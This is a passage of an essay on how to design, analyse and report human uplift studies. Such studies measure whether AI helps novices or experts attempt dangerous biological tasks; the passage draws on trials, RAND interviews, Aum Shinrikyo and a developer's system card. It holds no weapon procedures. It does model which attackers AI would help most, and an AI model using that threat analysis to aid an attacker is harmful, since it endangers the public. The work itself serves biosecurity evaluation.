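Pay also affects who volunteers. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that compensation could attract people who mainly want the money, and they say it shouldn't be large enough to be coercive. They assume that most studies will use college students who are already highly motivated and know the basics of AI. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since many people in its treatment arm never uploaded an image.

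### The average participant and the best one

On a hard task, a few attackers can account for most of the added danger even when the average uplift is small, as in the earlier example of those who practise for months. A misuse study should therefore look at its best performers as well as the average, especially since a group of attackers can give the job to its most capable member.

Small studies may not include anyone exceptional. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier uplift studies, including a laboratory trial by Anthropic with only eight people. If one person in 50 is unusually good at using AI for laboratory work, a treatment arm of five has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while an arm of 77, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, has about a 79% chance.

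The top scorer may just have been lucky. Suppose 100 people are equally able, each with a true score of 50, and luck gives their results a standard deviation of 10. The best of them will score about 75 on average, while the best of only ten such people will score about 65. The larger group appears to have a better top performer only because it has more people.

Comparing the best group in each arm tends to favor the larger arm. In RAND's biology exercise, eleven groups had AI and four didn't. If all the groups had come from the same population, and their scores had varied about as much as those of the standard groups, the best of the eleven would still have beaten the best of the four by about 0.45 points on average.

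Researchers can remove most of the luck from the top scores by using one task to pick the best performers and a second task of the same kind to measure them. If the average is 50 and half the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, someone who scored 75 on the first task would be expected to score about 62 or 63 on the second.

The best performers in the treatment arm should be compared with the best in the control arm, because some people in the treatment arm would have succeeded without AI. In the laboratory trial, about as many people completed all three core tasks without AI as with it, so there was no sign of uplift among the most successful participants on that measure, though very few people completed all three.

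### Choosing whom to recruit

Ordinary volunteers are the cheapest participants and the easiest to find in large numbers. They suit a study of how much AI helps a typical beginner, but most will be less persistent and less skilled with AI than a serious attacker.

Researchers can instead select high performers before random assignment, which avoids picking people afterwards who were merely lucky. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes three experiments on how attackers' biases affect their decisions. Participants first took a cybersecurity test that determined whether they could take part and in which division, then spent two days breaking into a simulated business network. The experiments ended with 19, 20 and 22 participants, so selecting people this way may lead to small samples.

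The choice of test matters because persistence, like subject expertise, raises success rates both with and without AI, while AI proficiency mainly raises them with AI. General ability may make little difference to uplift. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, control participants who did better on a nonverbal reasoning test had higher odds of succeeding at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). The odds ratio for participants with AI was almost the same, at 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62). The trial found no evidence that AI helped better reasoners more or less than others (P = 0.90), though it was big enough to detect only a large difference.

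Persistence would be harder to test for than skill. A short skills test can't identify people who keep working after repeated failure, but organisers might find them by setting a tedious practice project and inviting only those who finish it.

The third option is to pair each novice with an AI specialist who knows nothing about the subject. This represents a small group with one skilled AI user, and novices don't have to spend months learning the tools. Novices in the control group need partners too, preferably people who are good at searching the literature. Otherwise, the study measures the combined effect of AI and a second person. The study should also use more than a few specialists, because otherwise one exceptional specialist could account for much of the result.

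There is also disagreement about whether to study novices at all. The argument for studying them is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill on a large scale given the chance, a country of 300 million people contains about 300 such people. If the country has 200,000 biologists with PhDs, the expected number among them is 0.2. On these figures, experts would account for more of the added danger only if AI added over 1,500 times as much to an expert's chance of success as to a novice's.

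Experts will probably benefit from AI first, because they know what to ask and can judge the answers. By the time a study finds that beginners can complete a dangerous task with AI, people with some training may have been getting useful help for years. This is a strong argument for studying experts as an early warning, even if novices eventually account for more of the danger.

### What a real group had

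The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had much more time, money and staff than any participant in an uplift study. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme of the early 1990s as the most extensive known by a non-state group. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former insiders that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so the two accounts aren't independent, and the insiders were recalling events from many years before.

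The cult's leader ordered the programme after a humiliating election defeat in 1990. Members dismantled their facilities later that year because they feared a police raid, then started again in 1992 and were still trying in 1993. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the facilities, often without knowing their purpose. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done PhD work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

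Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that the cult failed despite impressive resources and high motivation, and that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many people claim. Bleek emphasises that the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. He thinks the cult probably never obtained an effective agent, and that several later obstacles would have stopped it anyway.

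The cult's chance of success on each attempt, q in the persistence formula, was probably close to zero. If q is 0.01%, even someone with only a 1% chance of quitting after each failure has about a 1% chance of eventual success. Money and determination help much more when an attacker already has a reasonable chance on each attempt, so a tool that raises a very low q could matter a lot to a group like this.

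It is hard to say whether AI would have done so. AI might have supplied knowledge the cult lacked or pointed out mistakes. But Bleek describes a group with short attention spans that gave little thought to technical problems, so its members might have ignored good advice. The laboratory trial also gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot from 2025 could have replaced years of practical experience.

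An attacker can also have a strong desire to cause harm without being patient with a particular task. The Aum cult moved from one biological agent to another and pursued chemical weapons in parallel, eventually killing people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Participants in an uplift study usually have to keep working on the task they were given, so the study can measure how AI affects their success at that task but not whether it would help an attacker find an easier one. Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept than Aum, and a group that chose its methods more carefully could do more harm with the same resources.

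## Designing, analysing and reporting a study with these factors in view

Researchers running an uplift study have to make all of these decisions at once, usually on a limited budget. Published accounts rarely explain how teams made their choices, so Paskov and colleagues at RAND interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems they had faced and how they dealt with them.

### What practitioners told RAND

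The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025. They began with people who had published uplift studies, asked them for more names, and approached 53 people in all. The 16 who agreed discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Nine of the studies were already public, four were under review, and the teams didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Seven of the 16 looked at worst-case misuse. Two researchers coded each transcript separately, and the team grouped the problems into nine challenges, including AI proficiency, which they call AI literacy.

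An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Paskov and colleagues conclude that proficiency threatens external validity (whether the result holds for people outside the study) if participants are more or less skilled than the target population. They say it also threatens internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference between the arms) if skill is unevenly spread or the researchers don't control for it.

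The point about internal validity is slightly overstated. In a properly randomised study, the arms differ in skill only by chance, and the confidence interval already accounts for that. Failing to control for skill makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Bias comes from things that happen to one arm only, such as a training course or its most skilled participants dropping out.

The interviewees suggested screening participants for skill, randomising within skill levels, training everyone, and adjusting the results afterwards. These methods are common in other kinds of trial, but Paskov and colleagues classify AI proficiency as a problem that such methods don't adequately solve. One good reason is that proficiency keeps changing, so results can go out of date even if a study uses all four methods. Another interviewee pointed out that the same people would perform differently six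 months later because they would be more used to language models.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, 13 were men, and only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others. The interviews are therefore a better guide to the problems of academic and non-profit researchers than to how developers run their own trials. The interviewees gave opinions about the remedies, but the interviewers didn't test whether any of the remedies works.

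### A study from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help a determined beginner who is good with AI. Its study uses a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one.

The organisers should start by defining the target population more precisely than "a determined beginner". They might specify people with at most two weeks of laboratory experience and six months of regular AI use, who are willing to spend 300 hours on the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining the population by both subject expertise and AI proficiency, then reporting how closely the actual participants match it, overall and in each arm. This lets readers see how far the sample is from the target population, though it won't make the right people volunteer.

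Before collecting data, the organisers should register the main outcome, the hour cap and the score that will count as "highly proficient". Otherwise they could try several cut-offs and publish the one with the most convenient result.

Researchers should then test participants' AI proficiency before assigning them to arms. A written quiz is the easiest option, but it may test the wrong thing. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) examines whether scores on such tests predict performance on AI-related tasks. It describes one test with 20 multiple-choice questions on topics such as logic systems and supervised learning. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still not notice a chatbot's mistake. A short practical exercise tests something closer to the skill that matters, though its scores will be noisy.

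Next, the organisers randomise within skill levels. If 12 of 40 participants are highly proficient, each arm gets exactly six of them, whereas simple randomisation into equal arms would have a 15% chance of putting eight or more in the treatment arm. This removes chance imbalances in whatever the test measured, but the arms can still differ in traits that nobody measured. It also doesn't change the makeup of the sample, in which 30% of participants are highly proficient even if the share in the target population is different.

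Both arms should receive the same AI training, so that its effect can be separated from that of the AI. Alternatively, the control arm can spend the same number of hours on searching and reading. Neither option gives beginners the skill of someone with six months of practice, so the organisers still need to recruit people with that much practice or give participants time to get it.

The model and tools should stay the same throughout the study. One of RAND's interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches everyone in the treatment arm on the same day, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. A developer testing its own model can freeze the version, but outside researchers often can't and may not know that the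 model has changed.

To keep AI out of the control arm, organisers can lend participants restricted laptops and block AI sites on the network. Some interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. An amnesty gives participants less reason to lie, though it won't catch everyone who broke the rules.

During the main task, the organisers should record each participant's progress at set times, measured in hours worked. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by asking for a best guess every half hour. The organisers can then use one long study to estimate uplift under several shorter time limits. These estimates are approximate because people pace themselves, and someone with 300 hours will work differently in the first 20 from someone who has only 20.

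Recording times also allows a better analysis than counting who finished. In the earlier example, people succeed at a rate of 0.01 an hour without AI and 0.02 with it, and they stop when they succeed. With 50 people in each arm and a cap of 156 hours, the organisers should expect about 40 successes in 3,950 hours of work without AI and about 48 in 2,390 hours with it. Dividing successes by hours gives rates of 0.01 and 0.02, so AI doubled people's speed. With a cap of 20 hours, they should expect about 9 successes in 906 hours without AI and 16.5 in 824 hours with it, and the rate with AI is again double the rate without it.

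People who run out of time still contribute the hours they worked, so this method avoids comparing only those who finished. But its estimates are still imprecise when few people succeed. With a 5-hour cap, the organisers should expect about two successes without AI and five with it, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.4 to 9. The method also assumes that people who dropped out would have done about as well as those who stayed. A single ratio is also misleading if people with AI start behind while they learn the tools and overtake the control arm later, so researchers should publish the whole curve for each arm.

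### Adjustment, subgroups and reweighting

After the study, researchers can adjust for participants' test scores by using them to predict how well each person would do, then comparing the arms after allowing for those predictions. If scores on a subject test have a correlation of 0.6 with results in both arms, adjusting for them improves precision about as much as recruiting 56% more people.

A test of AI proficiency is less useful for this purpose, because AI skill hardly affects results in the control arm. If test scores correlate at 0.6 with results in the treatment arm and not at all with results in the control arm, adjusting for them improves precision only about as much as recruiting 10% more participants. The main reason to test proficiency is to find out how uplift varies with it.

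Statistically adjusting for participants' AI skill doesn't change whom the estimate is about, so a study of beginners still estimates the effect for beginners. Adjustment is also safe only for variables that researchers measured before assigning participants to groups. The number of prompts someone sends is partly a result of having been given AI, so adjusting for it can remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

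Researchers can estimate uplift separately for each skill level to find out how much skilled users gain. Detecting a difference between the levels usually takes far more people than detecting the average effect. If half the participants are skilled, each estimate uses only half the sample, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as large as for the whole study. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the margin by about 1.4 again, so the margin for the difference is about twice as large as for the average effect.

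Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference between skilled and less skilled participants' gains that is as large as the average effect as it needs to detect the average effect itself. If the difference is half that size, it needs 16 times as many. If only 30% of participants are skilled, the first figure rises from four to nearly five. The study needs no extra people only when the groups' gains are very different, as in the earlier invented example, where highly proficient users gained 20 points and the others gained 2, a gap more than twice the average effect of 7.4.

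To learn whether skilled and unskilled users benefit differently, researchers need to test the difference between their gains. Researchers often check instead whether the effect is statistically significant in each group. Suppose skilled users gain 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 19, and unskilled users gain 8, with an interval from −1 to 17. Only the first gain is significant, but the two gains are just 2 points apart.

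Even a well-measured difference between skill levels doesn't show what training would achieve. People who are good with AI may also be younger, more curious or better educated, and those traits could account for some of their extra gain. Researchers have to randomly assign participants to training to find out what a beginner would gain by becoming proficient.

Reweighting makes a sample resemble a different population. Suppose 100 people took part in the study with an average uplift of 7.4 points, and 30 of them were highly proficient. To represent a population in which 70% are, researchers count each highly proficient person as 70/30 = 2.33 people and each of the others as 30/70 = 0.43. The average rises to 14.6 points, but it now depends heavily on 30 people. The usual measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size:

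(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / (30 × 2.33² + 70 × 0.43²) ≈ 57.

The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 57 equally weighted people. If only five of the 100 had been highly proficient, the same reweighting would have left it only about as precise as one from ten people. If none had been, no weighting could have made the sample represent highly proficient people.

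The same problem can be hidden within a skill category. If "highly proficient" means anyone who passed a half-hour test, giving those people more weight won't show what someone with a year of practice could do. For malicious users, researchers also have to guess what share of them falls into each category, since nobody has a representative survey of would-be attackers' AI skills.

### Being offered AI and using it well

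Some people who are offered AI ignore it, as most of the law students in Chen and Bao's experiment did. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI, so it measures the effect of being offered AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis because it keeps the fair comparison that randomisation created.

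Researchers can also estimate the effect of using the AI. Suppose 60% of the treatment arm use it, nobody in the control arm does, and the success rate is 6 percentage points higher in the treatment arm. If being offered the AI made no difference to people who didn't use it, the whole gain came from the 60% who did, and their success rate rose by 6 / 0.6 = 10 percentage points.

The guidelines recommend this calculation as a secondary check. Their example of compliance is using the assigned AI for more than 80% of tasks. That threshold could distort the result, because someone who used the AI for 60% of tasks probably benefited too, and the calculation would wrongly include that benefit in the estimate for heavier users.

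The effect of using AI well is harder to isolate. Suppose 40% of the treatment arm use it well and gain 20 points, while the rest use it badly and gain 2. The average gain is 9.2 points. Dividing that by the share who used AI well (0.4) gives 23, which is too high because the others also gained something. If the others had lost 5 points instead, the average gain would be 5 and the same division would give 12.5, which is too low.

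Dropping participants whose chat logs show that they used the AI badly can create apparent uplift where there is none. Suppose the AI has no effect, and each arm has 50 careful people, who succeed 40% of the time, and 50 careless people, who succeed 10% of the time. Both arms then succeed 25% of the time. If the researchers drop the 50 careless people from the treatment arm because their prompts were poor, that arm's success rate rises to 40%, and the AI appears to add 15 percentage points. The control arm still includes its careless people, because it has no chat logs from which the researchers could identify them.

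A test before assignment solves this problem because it identifies careless people in both arms. The researchers can then compare only the careful ones and correctly find 40% success with and without AI. To measure how much a proficient user gains, they should likewise compare high scorers on the proficiency test across the two arms.

### What researchers should report

The 28 formal criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover only benchmarks, which test a model without human participants. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers report participants' previous AI experience, any AI training, the models and tools they could use, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that researchers explain how they defined a novice and recruited people, what they did to prevent cheating, and how large an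 effect the study could have detected.

Most interviewees thought participants should have training or previous AI experience if a study is meant to measure the most a model could do. They often saw people use the AI less than expected, but some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot they could also search the internet. Studies should therefore report how much participants used both the AI and internet search.

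*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a useful sentence template in which researchers fill in the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated change and its interval, the comparison condition and the study period. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, the completed sentence would read roughly: "Among 153 novices, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models multiplied the rate of completing three core tasks by 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone." But the template has no separate place for AI proficiency, training or hours worked, so a team could complete it correctly and still leave out the facts that this result depends on most.

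The guidelines also call for large samples. They recommend planning for a fairly small effect (0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations) and a significance threshold of 0.005. A study then needs about 330 to 590 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, and roughly four times as many to compare skill levels. The median study in RAND's interviews had 110 participants. A team that can't afford 330 people can still follow the advice on testing, randomising and reporting, which costs less. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their authors acknowledge.

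Secrecy is the usual reason for omitting details from a report, and sometimes a good one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes reporting tiers for biology evaluations, including uplift studies. But it is rarely dangerous to publish participants' training, hours and pay.

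NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is planning a working group to define what biology evaluations should report. It warns that two results may be comparable as measures of task performance but not support the same conclusions about uplift or risk.

### Checking a developer's report

Developers publish few uplift trials that readers can check. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial across seven companies, the acquisition trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.

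In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic says it ran no uplift trials or other biology tests with new human participants because Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. The card does compare Opus 5 with people on one task, designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given to 57 specialists since 2018. This comparison isn't an uplift study, because nobody compared people with and without AI, but readers need much the same facts to interpret it.

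| Fact | Why readers need it | What Anthropic reports for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Prior AI experience | It affects how much help people can get from a model | Not given |
| Training, by arm | A course can teach the subject as well as the tool | Not given, and there were no arms |
| Hours allowed and used | Uplift changes with the cap | People were told to spend at most two to three hours; actual hours not given |
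| Tools | A larger toolkit can help more but takes time to learn | Models had a GPU, scientific software and a million tokens; people's tools not given |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide what a model could do | The biology tests included a version without safeguards |
| Pay | It affects who takes part and how hard they try | Anthropic mentions incentives but gives no details |

The missing facts matter because some of the 57 people took the test years before useful chatbots existed, while the most recent participants may have used one. If they did, the scores combine results from people working with and without AI.

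Anthropic's reason for skipping the trials is sensible if a weaker model always helps people less. That is probably true in general, but the medical trial by Bean and colleagues found that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of virology questions (0.59 against 0.56).

The evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 includes a protein-design project that each model had to complete alone in 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. A person watching could have told it to stop checking and continue, so the gap between the models might be much smaller for someone who uses them well. Three runs are also very few. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging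 and error-prone" even for experienced researchers, which is a good reason to test models with skilled users as well as alone.

### When a low result is reassuring

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends detailed description instead of hypothesis tests, partly because its authors think nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single go or no-go decision. But Anthropic has set numerical thresholds for its trials in advance and used the results to help choose safeguards. A developer that does this needs to know how large the uplift could plausibly be, as well as how people succeeded and failed.

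The upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than the estimate for judging whether a study rules out an unacceptable amount of uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, completion of the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. A developer willing to tolerate an increase of 10 points could find this reassuring about similar novices with four hours of training and 156 hours of work, but one willing to tolerate only 2 points could not, because the interval includes larger increases.

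A narrow interval can still be misleading if the task was too hard for everyone. If none of 100 people with AI succeed, their true success rate is probably below 3%, but it could be much higher for people given twice as long. Researchers can check for this by including an easier task on which earlier studies have found that AI helps. If the treatment arm does no better than the control arm on that task either, the study probably can't detect uplift.

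Researchers should also interpret high and low results differently. If poorly trained volunteers gain a lot from AI in a short study, a capable adversary may well be able to gain from it too, but the adversary might still gain a lot even if the volunteers gain little. A low result is therefore reassuring only about people who have no more AI skill, persistence, time or money than the participants had.

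| Decision question | Participants | Training | Cap | Main statistic | When a low result is reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does AI help people as they use it now? | A cross-section of present users | None, or ordinary tips | The time they would really spend | Risk difference for everyone offered AI | The upper limit is tolerable; applies to present users only |
| Could AI help a determined novice succeed? | Novices selected for persistence | Weeks of practice for both arms | Hundreds of hours, with results at several points | Success rate with AI, and risk difference | The upper limit is tolerable, practice scores had levelled off, and the task wasn't too hard to show a difference |
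| Does AI make trained people faster? | People with subject expertise | Practice until scores level off | Until about half the control arm succeeds | Ratio of success rates per hour | The upper limit of the speed-up is small |
| Could a group with one skilled AI user succeed? | Novices paired with AI specialists, or with good literature searchers in the control arm | Little for the novices | Several weeks | Difference in success between teams | Only with many teams and several different specialists |
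| Can a novice get an agent to do the task? | People who have never used the agent | Public instructions only | A token and money budget as well as hours | Share who succeed, alongside the agent's results when experts run it | The agent also fails when experts run it on a large budget; lasts until a better model or scaffold appears |
| Is a new model more dangerous than the last one? | One pool, randomised between the two models and a control arm | The same for everyone | The same for everyone | Difference between the models | The upper limit of the difference is small and the old model's uplift was tolerable |
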